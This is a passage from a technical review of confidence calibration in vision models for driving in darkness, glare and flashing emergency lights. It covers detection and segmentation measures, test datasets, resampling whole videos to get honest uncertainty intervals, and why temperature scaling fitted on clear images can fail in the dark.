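| Test images | LaECE₀ | LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 20.3 | 57.2 |
| Cityscapes with simulated fog | 18.5 | 69.4 |
| Cityscapes with mixed corruptions | 21.4 | 80.2 |

Detection became much worse on the damaged images, but the calibration error (LaECE₀) barely rose and was slightly lower in fog. Someone who looked only at LaECE₀ might conclude that the detector coped well with fog.

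Oksuz and colleagues found similar results on real driving images. After they corrected a Faster R-CNN detector's scores, its LaECE was 9.5% on 45,000 images from BDD100K. According to Taylor and colleagues' summary, the detector missed 58% of the objects, but only 13% of its boxes were wrong.

LRP has its own weakness as a measure for road safety, because it gives a missed object and a false alarm the same weight. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold with the lowest LRP will usually be too high. Engineers could keep Kuzucu and colleagues' procedure but choose the threshold that minimizes Taylor and colleagues' cost.

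### Unreadable areas in segmentation

A segmentation network gives every pixel a class, such as road or car, so it has no missing boxes. The usual accuracy measure is intersection over union (IoU), here applied to pixels. For each class, it divides the correctly labelled pixels by those that belong to the class, in the image or in the network's output:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP counts pixels correctly labelled "car", FP counts other pixels labelled "car", and FN counts car pixels with another label. These counts ignore confidence, so a network that confidently mislabels a black corner of the image does as well as one that gives the same wrong labels low confidence.

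Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool addressed this in 2019 with the uncertainty-aware IoU, or UIoU. People mark the parts of each night image that they cannot read, and add the true classes there with the help of a daytime image of the same place. The network's answer counts as "invalid" wherever its score is below a threshold θ. UIoU is then

UIoU = (TP + TI) / (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI)

TI counts unreadable pixels that the network marks invalid, and FI counts readable ones that it marks invalid.

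In this example, a car covers 1,000 pixels, 400 of which are unreadable. A network labels 600 of the car's pixels correctly, 500 in the readable part and 100 in the unreadable part, and mislabels 100 road pixels as "car". Its IoU is 600/1,100, or 0.55. The table shows how UIoU changes with the network's confidence scores.

| Pixels scored below θ | TP | TI | FP | FN | FI | UIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
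| None | 600 | 0 | 100 | 400 | 0 | 0.55 |
| All unreadable car pixels and 50 correct readable ones | 450 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0.77 |
| Every pixel | 0 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 600 | 0.40 |

UIoU rewards low scores in unreadable areas without rewarding them everywhere, but it doesn't measure calibration. With θ at 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same, so a network could be very overconfident on every pixel it keeps. Averaging UIoU over many values of θ makes the result less dependent on a single threshold but doesn't turn the scores into probabilities.

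UIoU also depends on what human annotators can see. An annotator may mark part of a processed image unreadable even though a faint car is still detectable in the sensor's original values. Annotators can use a daytime image to check the road and buildings, but not a car that was there only at night.

### What the test images contain

The same detector can seem safe or dangerous depending on the images used to test it. These images come from three main sources: photographs degraded by software, photographs taken under controlled conditions, and recordings from real roads.

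ImageNet-C (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) contains images artificially damaged in 15 ways, including changes to brightness and contrast. ImageNet-ES (Baek and colleagues, 2024) consists of real photographs of pictures on a screen, taken with different camera settings and with the room lights on or off. ACDC (Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) contains street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. BDD100K and GLARE both come from dashboard cameras in the United States, and GLARE (Gray and colleagues, 2022) covers traffic signs in sun glare.

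| Set | Size | Light | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 50,000 photographs, each damaged in 75 ways | Artificial brightness and contrast | One class per image |
| ImageNet-ES | About 202,000 photographs | Room light, exposure, gain and aperture | One class per image |
| ACDC | About 4,000 images | A quarter at night | Class of each pixel, unreadable areas |
| BDD100K | 100,000 labelled frames from separate clips | Day, night, dawn or dusk | Boxes, time of day, weather |
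| GLARE | 2,157 images from 33 videos | Sun glare | Boxes on traffic signs |

ImageNet-C is a poor substitute for night images. Its brightness setting only makes images lighter. At the highest level, it adds half the full range to each pixel's brightness, which saturates every pixel that started above the midpoint. The contrast setting shrinks differences to as little as 5% of their original size, so a gap of 200 grey levels becomes 10. But it adds no noise, so software could recover much of the scene by stretching the contrast again, which wouldn't work on a noisy night image.

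ImageNet-ES has real sensor noise and saturation, and it repeats each picture under many settings, so researchers can separate the effect of the light from that of the subject. But the pictures are shown on a screen, which produces its own light, so switching off the room lights doesn't darken them as nightfall darkens a road. Researchers can't use either set to measure how many objects a detector misses, since each image has only one class.

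ACDC and BDD100K contain real images of roads at night. ACDC pairs each image with one taken at about the same place in good conditions, which helps separate the effect of darkness from that of the location. BDD100K is much larger, but its night label covers both bright city streets and unlit roads. GLARE contains real daytime glare, which is weak evidence about headlamps at night because the same flare removes far more contrast from a dark scene than from a bright one.

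None of these five sets has labels for flashing emergency lights. The driving set nuImages, on which Oksuz and colleagues trained their vehicle detectors, appears to label whether an emergency vehicle's lights are flashing. Such a label would help engineers find suitable scenes, but one labelled frame can't show how a detector's confidence score changes as the lamp turns on and off. Even two frames a second would be too few to follow a lamp that flashes at 1.3 Hz.

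### Testing a flashing light

ECE, the Brier score and AUROC don't depend on the order of a video's frames, so they can't show whether misses are scattered or come in the long runs that a flashing light can cause.

Testing how flashing lights affect calibration requires continuous video of the same vehicle with its lights on and off, and its true position marked in every frame.

The score range over one flash cycle, the highest score minus the lowest, shows how much the score swings, but not whether it falls below the detection threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, a detector still reports a car whose score falls from 0.99 to 0.60 but misses one whose score falls from 0.35 to 0.15, even though the second fall is smaller. Frames with no box on the vehicle have no score, so testers should count them separately instead of ignoring them.

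The longest run below the threshold is more directly useful. If it lasts L frames, the camera records f frames a second and the approaching car travels at v metres a second, then

time without a detection = L / f

distance without a detection = v × L / f

Frames with no box belong in the run too.

The longest run tends to grow with recording length, so only recordings of equal length can be compared fairly. Feldman and colleagues' 15-second recordings contain about 20 cycles of a 1.3 Hz lamp. If a dangerously long gap occurs in one cycle out of 50, a recording of 20 cycles has a 67% chance of containing none. Testers could also report the share of cycles with a gap longer than, say, 0.3 seconds, because that share doesn't grow with recording length.

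A single average over easy and hard conditions can hide the worst failures. Ferdous found that ECE was mostly between 0.02 and 0.12, but in the darkest condition it was 0.65 for Qwen2-VL's stated confidence and 0.61 for its internal confidence. If the other 18 conditions averaged 0.07, the overall average for stated confidence would be only 0.10.

Pooling conditions can also greatly inflate AUROC. Suppose 100 daytime boxes all have a score of 0.9 and 95 are right, while 100 night boxes all have a score of 0.5 and 50 are right. AUROC is 0.5 within each condition, because identical scores can't separate the right boxes from the wrong ones. Combining the two sets raises it to 0.78, mainly because daytime boxes have higher scores and are more often right.

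Tests with flashing lights would be more useful if they reported separate results for each level of surrounding light, distance, lamp and exposure instead of one average. They should give these conditions in physical units where possible, such as lux and metres, so that another team can repeat the test. Oksuz and colleagues tested artificially damaged images at three levels of severity and did not penalise a detector for rejecting the most severely damaged ones, which might show too little for reliable detection. A test of emergency lights could also allow rejections, but it should record how often they happen, because the car still has to act when its detector rejects an image.

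### Why 900 frames are not 900 samples

A 30-second video at 30 frames a second has 900 frames, but they may all show the same police car, lights and road. A detector that fails on one frame will probably fail on many others, so treating the frames as independent makes the results look far more certain than they are.

A standard formula estimates how many independent samples the frames are worth:

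effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of frames, m is the number from each video, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same video, from 0 for no correlation to 1 when all frames in a video give the same result. If ρ is 0.5, then 900 frames count as 900 independent samples if they come from 900 videos, about 58 if they come from 30 videos, and about two if they come from one. At this correlation, one video can never count as more than two independent samples, so filming the same scene for longer hardly helps.

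Resampling by video, also called a cluster bootstrap, takes this into account:

1. Keep all the frames of each video together, including those with missed objects.
2. Draw as many videos as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Compute the measure on all the frames drawn.
4. Repeat this about 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

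Suppose a detector draws 90 boxes in each of ten night videos and gives every box a confidence score of 0.90. In eight videos all the boxes are right, and in the other two only half are. That makes 810 of the 900 boxes right, so the detector seems perfectly calibrated. Resampling single frames gives a 95% interval of about 88% to 92% for the share correct, while resampling whole videos gives 75% to 100%. With only ten videos, the detector might be anywhere from 15 percentage points overconfident to 10 points underconfident.

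To compare two detectors, testers should draw the same videos for both each time and compute the difference between their results. Otherwise, a draw with many hard videos could count against only one of them. When engineers set a threshold or correct the scores, they should also keep all the frames of a video together, in either the fitting set or the test set.

GLARE's 2,157 images come from 33 videos, so resampling should treat them as 33 groups. BDD100K's labelled frames come from separate clips, so they are closer to independent, although clips from the same drive may resemble each other.

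Resampling whole videos often gives too narrow an interval when there are fewer than about 20 of them. With only one, every draw returns the same video, so the interval has no width. Testers can instead resample blocks of several flash cycles within that video, but the interval then applies only to that car, lamp and place. They would learn more about a detector from twenty short recordings of different vehicles than from an hour of film of one.

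## Temperature scaling and why a fit on clear images fails in the dark

Temperature scaling, the simplest way to correct miscalibrated scores, divides the network's raw outputs by one fitted number. It works well when the images in use resemble the ones used to fit the number. Engineers usually fit it on clear images, and in the dark the same number can leave most of the error in place or even increase it.

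### Fitting the temperature

Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling as a calibration method in 2017. It simplifies Platt scaling, an older method that fits two numbers to a classifier's outputs. Temperature scaling replaces softmax(z) with

softmax(z / T)

where z is the list of logits and T, the temperature, is a positive number. In the earlier example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 gave "car" a score of 0.84. With T = 2 the score falls to 0.63, and with T = 0.5 it rises to 0.98. As T grows without limit, each of K classes approaches a score of 1/K. As T approaches zero, the top class approaches a score of 1.

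Engineers fit T after training, in four steps:

1. Keep the network fixed, run it on labelled images that it did not train on, and save the logits.
2. Divide all the logits by a trial value of T and apply softmax.
3. Take the score of the correct class in each image and average −log of these scores. This average is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the same cross-entropy loss that training minimises.
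4. Change T until the average is as low as possible.

The fit can correct overconfidence that training caused, even though both minimise the same loss. A network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, so larger logits keep lowering the training loss. The held-out images include mistakes, and confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. If the correct class has a score of 0.001, that image adds 6.9 to the sum. For an overconfident network, the held-out loss is therefore lowest at a T above 1.

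At the best T,

average of z_correct = average of (p₁z₁ + … + p_K z_K)

where z_correct is the logit of the correct class and p₁ to p_K are the scaled scores. In other words, the correct classes have logits as large, on average, as the scaled scores predict. This balance holds for the held-out images, and nothing in the fit extends it to others. Guo and colleagues state the assumption openly: the training, held-out and test images all come from the same distribution.

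Dividing the logits by a positive number T keeps them in the same order, so the network chooses the same class and its accuracy doesn't change. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.53% to 1.26%. Finding T took a fraction of a second.

More recent networks give similar results on clean images. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), scaling reduced the ECE of a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 from 4.16% to 1.14%. It had little effect on networks already trained with a method for improving calibration, and the ECE of one of these rose slightly, from 0.60% to 0.70%.

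### What one number can repair

Temperature scaling can correct overconfidence or underconfidence that is roughly uniform across predictions. Most of the calibration error on clean images seems to be of this kind. When Guo and colleagues also tried vector scaling, which fits a separate multiplier for each class, the multipliers came out almost equal. Matrix scaling, a more flexible version, fits about 10,000 parameters for 100 classes. It overfitted the held-out images and raised the 110-layer network's ECE to 25.49%.

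When a network is overconfident on some images and underconfident on others, a single T cannot correct both. Suppose a two-class network gives half of the held-out images a score of 0.98 and is right on 99% of them. It gives the other half a score of 0.88 and is right on only 70%. The NLL is lowest at T = 1.43, which changes the scores to 0.94 and 0.80. The network is now overconfident by 10 percentage points instead of 18 on the second group, but underconfident by 5 on the first, where it was almost calibrated before.

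Lowering the NLL doesn't always lower the calibration error either. In *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to choose a temperature for each image from the gap between its two largest logits. Between the 30th and 80th passes through the data, the NLL fell by 15% while the ECE rose by 8%. A single T is much less flexible than a network, which limits this problem, but it is also chosen to minimise the NLL.

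No value of T can separate right answers from wrong ones when both have the same score. With two classes or a sigmoid, scaling never changes the order of the scores, so the error-detection AUROC stays the same. With three or more classes, scaling can reorder some images because the score also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. The AUROC may then rise or fall slightly.

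For a detector that uses sigmoids, a T above 1 moves every score toward 0.5, which raises low scores. With T = 2, the police car's score of 0.03 would become 0.15, still below a threshold of 0.25. A box that originally scored 0.10 would just pass, but lowering the threshold to 0.10 without scaling would keep the same boxes, including the same false alarms. Scaling can't recover an object that has no box, because there is no logit to divide.

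### A fit that sharpens scores in the dark

The clearest example of a clean-image fit backfiring is Ferdous's test of a small vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, on food photographs. Ferdous fitted a temperature T to the model's stated confidence on clean images and applied it unchanged to all 19 conditions. Ferdous doesn't explain how T acts on a score written as text, so the calculation below assumes that T divides the log-odds of the stated score s, log(s/(1 − s)).

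On clean images, the model's confidence was usually 0.90, but it was right 99% of the time, so it was underconfident. The log-odds of 0.90 are 2.20 and those of 0.99 are 4.60. Scaling the first to match the second requires T = 2.20/4.60, or 0.48, close to the fitted value of 0.50. Dividing by 0.50 doubles the log-odds, which raises the confidence from 0.90 to 0.988. Ferdous reports that the gap between confidence and accuracy on clean images shrinks from 0.09 to 0.002.

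In the darkest condition, the average stated confidence was 0.87, which is a log-odds of 1.90. Doubling the log-odds to 3.80 raises the confidence to 0.978. Accuracy there was 0.22, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 0.65 to 0.76. The reported ECE rose from 0.650 to 0.756.

The same calculation applies to the other lighting conditions. The last column below assumes a stated confidence of 0.90, except in the darkest condition, where it assumes 0.87.

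| Brightness | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | Gap after, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| × 0.5, with noise | 0.99 | 0.103 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| × 0.3, with noise | 0.92 | 0.039 | 0.067 | 0.068 |
| × 0.15, with noise | 0.22 | 0.650 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| × 1.6 | 0.98 | 0.080 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| × 2.2 | 0.93 | 0.061 | 0.057 | 0.058 |
| × 3.0 | 0.87 | 0.055 | 0.116 | 0.118 |

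Raising a score from 0.90 to 0.988 improves calibration only if accuracy is above about 0.944, the midpoint between the two. This rule predicts whether ECE rose or fell in 18 of the 19 conditions. The exception is the middle level of glare, where accuracy was 0.93 and ECE fell very slightly, although scaling made the Brier score worse.

Ferdous's discussion singles out the darkest condition, but ECE also rose with moderate low light, the strongest glare, the strongest motion blur and the lowest resolution. Accuracy in those four conditions was still between 0.87 and 0.93, so a temperature fitted on clear images can worsen calibration even when the model is right most of the time.

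ECE rose because the model was underconfident on clean images and overconfident in the dark, so the clean fit raised scores that should have been lowered. Ferdous attributes the failure to a nearly constant signal, which rescaling cannot give information it never contained. That explains why scaling doesn't make the stated confidence better at identifying errors, but it doesn't explain the rise in ECE, because a constant score of 0.22 would have had almost no calibration error in the darkest condition.

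Fitting T on the dark images would not have solved the problem either. Dividing log-odds by a positive number can't move a score from above 0.5 to below it, so a stated confidence of 0.87 would stay at least 0.28 above the accuracy of 0.22. A softmax over the four options could lower the confidence to 0.25, close to the accuracy, but only by giving all four options the same score in every image.

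The fitted temperature is uncertain because the model made so few mistakes on clean images. If its accuracy on them had been 97%, which is within the study's 95% interval, the same calculation would give T = 0.63. With no mistakes, the NLL would keep falling as T approached zero, and every score would approach 1. The very low ECE of 0.002 also depends on only about 100 photographs.

### When the network is already overconfident

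Most image classifiers are slightly overconfident on clean images, so the fit gives a T above 1 and lowers their confidence scores. This helps in the dark too, though often not enough. The table shows an invented two-class network whose logit gap is 4 on clear images, 3 at dusk and 2.5 in the dark. The fit on clear images gives T = 1.82.

| Images | Accuracy | Score before | Score after | T that would match the accuracy |
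|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.82 |
| Dusk | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 2.73 |
| Dark | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.80 | None |

Scaling reduces the gap in all three conditions, but the network is still overconfident by 30 percentage points in the dark. Only an infinite temperature would bring the score in the dark down to 0.50.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues found this pattern in real classifiers in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They tested networks on two standard photograph sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 16 kinds of artificial damage at five strengths. Temperature scaling kept ECE low when the damage was slight, but ECE rose significantly as the damage increased. The scaled networks were still clearly better calibrated than the unscaled ones, although methods that average several predictions tended to do better still. In a smaller test on rotated and shifted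 digits, temperature scaling had a worse Brier score than nearly all the other corrections.

The type of damage also matters. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that, on artificially damaged CIFAR-100 photographs, temperature scaling often improved on the uncorrected network but became much less effective under severe damage, especially noise. Dark images are noisy, so temperature scaling may also work poorly for night driving.

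*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* measured how the best temperature changes as images become more corrupted. It fitted T on a fifth of ImageNet's validation images and tested the networks on the corrupted images in ImageNet-C. Most networks were slightly overconfident on clean images and became more so as the corruption increased, so the temperature they needed rose further above the one fitted on clean images.

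Larger networks and networks without convolutions were better calibrated on damaged images. Both kept this advantage after temperature scaling, and for larger networks it became clearer. A temperature fitted on clear images may therefore hold up better on a large, modern network than on those tested in 2019. However, ImageNet-C contains no darkened images, so the result may not apply to an unlit road.

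One family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was underconfident on clean images, like Qwen2-VL. Before scaling, it could appear better calibrated on damaged images than on clean ones, because its underconfidence offset the usual drift toward overconfidence. Scaling on clean images removed the underconfidence, and the family's calibration error then rose with the damage, as in the other families.

Leaving a network underconfident is a poor protection against bad light, because a margin that suits one level of darkness would be wrong for another and would make the scores too low by day. The same study tested this approach with label smoothing, which lowers a network's confidence during training. Before scaling, the amount of smoothing that gave the best calibration varied with the strength of the damage. After scaling, the networks trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every strength.

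### Satellite images under cloud

Fitting T on clear images can also have almost no effect. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of features) on four sets of satellite and aerial photographs. They trained a simple classifier on each encoder's features and fitted T on 400 clear images. Without refitting T, they then added simulated cloud at five strengths, covering from about a fifth of the image to all of it.

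At the third strength, the encoders' average accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.34. The table gives average ECE for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and for those pretrained on ordinary photographs.

| Pretraining images | Clear, unscaled | Cloud, unscaled | Cloud, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite or aerial | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

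On clear images, the classifiers' confidence was off by only 3 or 4 percentage points on average, so the fit had little to correct. As a rough illustration using log-odds, correcting a score of 0.87 to match an accuracy of 0.84 takes a T of about 1.15. That temperature would lower a score of 0.74 under cloud only to 0.71, still far above the accuracy of 0.34. If a network is well calibrated on clear images, its scores on them give almost no indication of how overconfident it will become under cloud.

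Some encoders' ECE changed by more than these averages, in both directions. At the same cloud strength, scaling lowered ECE for six encoders and raised it for ten. The largest decrease, 0.066, was for Prithvi, a satellite model whose unscaled ECE was about 0.59. The largest increase, 0.069, was for Swin-Tiny, which before scaling had been the best calibrated encoder under cloud, with an ECE of about 0.09. The likely reason is that Prithvi was overconfident on clear images and Swin-Tiny was underconfident, so the fit lowered Prithvi's scores and raised Swin-Tiny's.

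Temperature scaling looked better when measured by NLL than by ECE. For ViT-L/16, a vision transformer, it lowered NLL at this cloud strength but raised ECE by 0.007, so an engineer who checked only NLL would conclude that scaling had worked.

Lehmann and colleagues simulated cloud seen from above, which differs from darkness on a road. They also simulated sensor noise, which is closer to what a camera records at night and harmed calibration more. At the third noise strength, the unscaled ECE of the satellite and aerial encoders averaged 0.69. They report temperature scaling results only for cloud, so it's unclear whether scaling would have helped with noise.

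### When a fit on clear images still helps

For a group of predictions with similar scores, scaling reduces the calibration error only if the accuracy is closer to the new score than to the old one. If the scores are above 0.5 and the network is overconfident on clear images, the fitted temperature T is above 1 and scaling lowers the scores. Scaling then helps in any light that makes the network more overconfident. If the network is instead underconfident on clear images, scaling raises the scores and helps only while accuracy stays above the midpoint between the old and new scores. For Qwen2-VL, that midpoint was about 0.944.

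Bad light can also make a detector underconfident, as when flashing lights lower the scores of real cars. Suppose boxes with a score of 0.70 are correct 80% of the time under those lights. If T = 2 was fitted on daytime images, where the detector was overconfident, it would lower the score to 0.60 and double the calibration error from 0.10 to 0.20.

Even when the correction is in the right direction, it is large enough only if the lighting changes mildly. Overcast daylight or early dusk may be mild enough, if accuracy falls only slightly and the scores still separate right answers from wrong ones. The clear images used for the fit must also include enough mistakes to determine T. If the network is right on 99 of 100 images, the fit has only one mistake to use.

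Engineers can check the sign with labelled images from the dark condition. With 100 independent images, they can estimate accuracy to within about 10 percentage points at worst. That is precise enough to reveal that a model with an average score of 0.87 is right only 22% of the time, but not to distinguish an accuracy of 0.92 from one of 0.95, a difference that decided whether scaling helped or harmed Qwen2-VL.

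## Corrections that take the lighting into account

A detector needs separate temperatures for day and night if boxes with the same score are correct more often in one than in the other. Suppose boxes with a score of 0.95 are correct 95% of the time by day but only 70% of the time at night. The daytime scores need no correction, so T is 1. The log-odds of 0.95 are 2.94 and those of 0.70 are 0.85, so the night scores need a T of 2.94/0.85, or about 3.5. Fitting one temperature to an equal mix of day and night boxes gives a T of about 1.9, which lowers every 0.95 to 0.825.

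| Temperature fitted on | T | New score | Error by day | Error at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.25 too high |
| Night | 3.5 | 0.70 | 0.25 too low | 0 |
| Equal mix | 1.9 | 0.825 | 0.125 too low | 0.125 too high |

On the mixed images, 82.5% of the boxes are correct, so the pooled calibration error is zero even though the scores are wrong by 12.5 percentage points in both conditions. A more flexible formula that used only the score wouldn't help, because the day and night boxes all start with a score of 0.95 and would get the same corrected score. A correction that works in both conditions needs other information, such as the time of day, the image itself or the scores on other recent images.

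### Fitting on artificially degraded images

Engineers who have no labelled night images can add noise to clear labelled images instead. The labels stay valid because the noise doesn't change what a photograph shows. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, added random noise at ten strengths to the images they used for fitting. They set the strengths so that accuracy fell in even steps from its normal level to chance, and then fitted the usual corrections.

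They tested 11 image classifiers on other images with many kinds of damage, including rotation and the corruptions in ImageNet-C. The expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.153 with no correction. Temperature scaling lowered it to 0.106 when fitted on clean images and to 0.074 when fitted on noisy ones. The gap between clean and noisy fitting was larger for isotonic regression, which passes the scores through a rising step function. Its average ECE was 0.152 when fitted on clean images, almost the same as with no correction, and 0.060 when fitted on noisy ones.

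The noisy fit lowered the error of all 11 networks with isotonic regression, but only nine with temperature scaling. For VGG19, an ImageNet network, it raised the error of temperature scaling from 0.045 to 0.093, which was worse than the 0.057 without any correction.

A fit on a mixture of clean and damaged images has the same weakness as the fit on day and night boxes. It settles on a compromise that depends on how much of each the engineer put in. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, tried two ways of using degraded copies, one of which avoids the compromise. They made five increasingly pixelated copies of a labelled set and kept the clean original, for six sets in all. Surrogate temperature scaling fits one T to all six together. Surrogate adaptive calibration has four steps:

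1. Fit a separate T to each of the six sets and record the network's average score on each.
2. Collect a batch of new images, which need no labels.
3. Find the set whose average score is closest to the batch's average score.
4. Use that set's T for the whole batch.

The single T improved on ordinary temperature scaling when the damage was severe but did worse when it was slight, as expected of a compromise. The adaptive version did well in both cases. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of the ImageNet classes, ordinary temperature scaling had an ECE of 16.1%, the single T 15.9% and the adaptive version 10.7%. On Office-Home, which contains photographs, clip art and product pictures of household objects, the adaptive version averaged 14.3%, slightly worse than the uncorrected networks' 14.0%.

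The adaptive version relies on scores falling when accuracy does. In Ferdous's darkest condition, Qwen2-VL's accuracy collapsed but its stated confidence hardly fell. Matching average scores would probably have paired those dark images with a mildly damaged set and chosen much too low a temperature. Flashing lights also cause trouble within a single batch. Salvador and colleagues found that a batch of 100 images was enough, but at 30 frames a second, that many frames span more than three seconds, or about four cycles of a 1.3 Hz lamp. The method would average frames with the lamp on and off, and give them all the same temperature.

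Salvador and colleagues left brightness, contrast and saturation out of their corruption tests because their networks had seen such changes in training. Pixelation doesn't look much like darkness, so for night driving engineers could instead simulate a sensor that collects 40 electrons per pixel rather than 9,000, with the matching noise. The two 2026 calibration studies discussed below include neither group's method in their main comparisons, so it is unclear how well degraded copies work for current networks.

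### Reweighting labelled images to resemble new ones

If a labelled collection already contains some night images, engineers can make them count for more. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 labelled boxes come from daytime images and 100 from night images, and the car is now driving at night. Giving each night box a weight of 10 and each day box a weight of 0 makes the fit return the night temperature of 3.5. In general, the weight is

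w(x) = (how common images like x are in the new conditions) / (how common they are in the labelled set)

Engineers can weight the labelled images without naming the lighting conditions. They train a second classifier to tell new images from labelled ones, using the features the network extracts. If the two sets are the same size and the classifier gives a labelled image a probability d of being new, the image's weight is d/(1 − d). A labelled dusk image with d = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, while a noon image with d = 0.1 gets 0.11.

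Two methods from 2020, CPCS and TransCal, use such weights to fit a temperature. According to Salvador and colleagues, CPCS minimises a weighted Brier score, and TransCal minimises a weighted ECE with extra terms to reduce bias and variance. Both need new weights for every type and strength of damage.

The weights fail when the two sets barely overlap. Suppose 5 of 1,000 labelled images have a weight of 180 each and the other 995 have a weight of 0.1. The number of equally weighted images that would give as much information is about

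(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 999.5² / 162,010 ≈ 6

Six images are far too few to fit a temperature reliably. If no labelled image resembles an unlit road, weighting the images can't make up for its absence. In that case, the second classifier separates the sets almost perfectly, so its probabilities are close to 0 or 1, where small errors cause huge errors in the weights.

Salvador and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On ImageNet-Sketch, where drawings are easy to tell from photographs, CPCS had an ECE of 38.8% and TransCal 52.2%, compared with 22.3% for no correction. On Office-Home, where the researchers had trained each network to extract similar features from both kinds of image, TransCal was the best of the six approaches tested, with an average ECE of 11.3% compared with 13.9% for ordinary temperature scaling. However, Deshmukh and colleagues note in their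 survey that a detector's calibration can worsen under new conditions even after training has made the features similar.

Unlabelled images can also correct the network itself. In the earlier example of batch normalisation, darkness distorted the internal signals because the stored average and spread came from daylight images. Replacing these with the average and spread of the dark images, μ = 1 and σ = 0.4, restores the daylight signals of +1 and −1. Salvador and colleagues report that another group tried this in 2020 and improved both accuracy and calibration on ImageNet-C, but lowered accuracy on newly collected ordinary photographs. The method can restore the size of the signals, but it enlarges their noise by the same factor.

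### Adjusting for unfamiliar inputs

Instead of correcting a whole batch, software can choose a temperature for each prediction according to how unfamiliar its input is. *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios* (2023) introduced density-aware calibration, which compares an image's features with those of its nearest neighbours among known images. It does this in several layers of the network and sets

T(x) = w₀ + w₁s₁ + … + w_L s_L

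where s₁ to s_L are the average distances to the neighbours in each of L layers, and the weights w are fitted on a labelled set. With one layer, w₀ = 0.5 and w₁ = 0.25, a daytime image at a distance of 2 gets T = 1 and a night image at a distance of 12 gets T = 3.5. Both corrections are then right, and nobody had to label the image as day or night.

The method's weak point is the fit, because if the labelled images all lie at distances between 1 and 3, they provide little evidence about the right temperature at a distance of 12. Distance also doesn't reflect whether the neighbours belong to the predicted class, a limitation that *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2024) identifies.

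Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, adapted the idea to detectors that locate objects in three dimensions. Their camera-based detector, PETR, combines images from six cameras. It represents each possible object by a query, a list of 256 numbers from which it computes the class and the box. The researchers collected the queries that had matched real objects in training and fitted a model of how densely such queries fill the space. At run time, they measure how far a new query's log-density is from its usual value, in standard deviations, and call the result z. The temperature becomes

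T × [1 + γ tanh(s × z)]

where s is a fitted number, and tanh keeps its result between −1 and 1. With their chosen γ of 0.2, unfamiliarity can change the temperature by at most 20%. This prevents extreme corrections, but it is far too little for the example at the start of this section. A daytime T of 1 could only rise to 1.2, which would lower a night score from 0.95 to 0.92 instead of 0.70.

The table shows PETR's detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) on artificially damaged driving images, as a percentage averaged over three strengths of damage. Each correction was fitted separately for each class on ordinary images.

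| Damage | Temperature scaling | With density | Isotonic regression | With density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 11.2 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 6.5 |
| Brightness | 11.8 | 11.8 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Fog | 8.4 | 8.1 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Motion blur | 9.3 | 8.8 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Snow | 10.7 | 10.5 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Average | 10.3 | 9.7 | 7.4 | 7.2 |

Density helped most in darkness and hardly at all with excess brightness, the closest of the five conditions to glare. The researchers show that the method did detect the change, as queries became steadily less familiar with increasing brightness, but detecting an unfamiliar input doesn't determine how large the correction should be. Combined with isotonic regression, density made calibration worse in fog and motion blur, although it lowered the localisation-aware error (LaECE) in all five conditions.

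Isotonic regression, the ordinary correction, produced most of the improvement. It lowered PETR's average D-ECE under damage from 13.0% to 7.4%, and adding density lowered it further, to 7.2%. Beemelmanns and colleagues write that under damage, ordinary corrections leave the error close to the uncorrected detector's. This is true of the versions fitted to all classes together, which had errors of about 12%, but not of those fitted to each class separately.

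Raising the limit γ from 0.2 to 0.4 left the error of temperature scaling with density almost unchanged, at 9.7%, so the choice of limit doesn't explain the small gain. The density model took about 9 ms for a batch of 300 on an A100 data-centre graphics card, while a simpler one took 0.6 ms and was nearly as good.

The unfamiliarity of an input also doesn't show whether the detector is overconfident or underconfident. If flashing lights make a detector underconfident, a correction that raises T for unfamiliar inputs pushes scores above 0.5 further down.

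### Adjusting by the rank of the score

*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, from June 2026, sets the temperature by where a score ranks among the scores of the labelled set:

T(x) = a × (1 − q) + b

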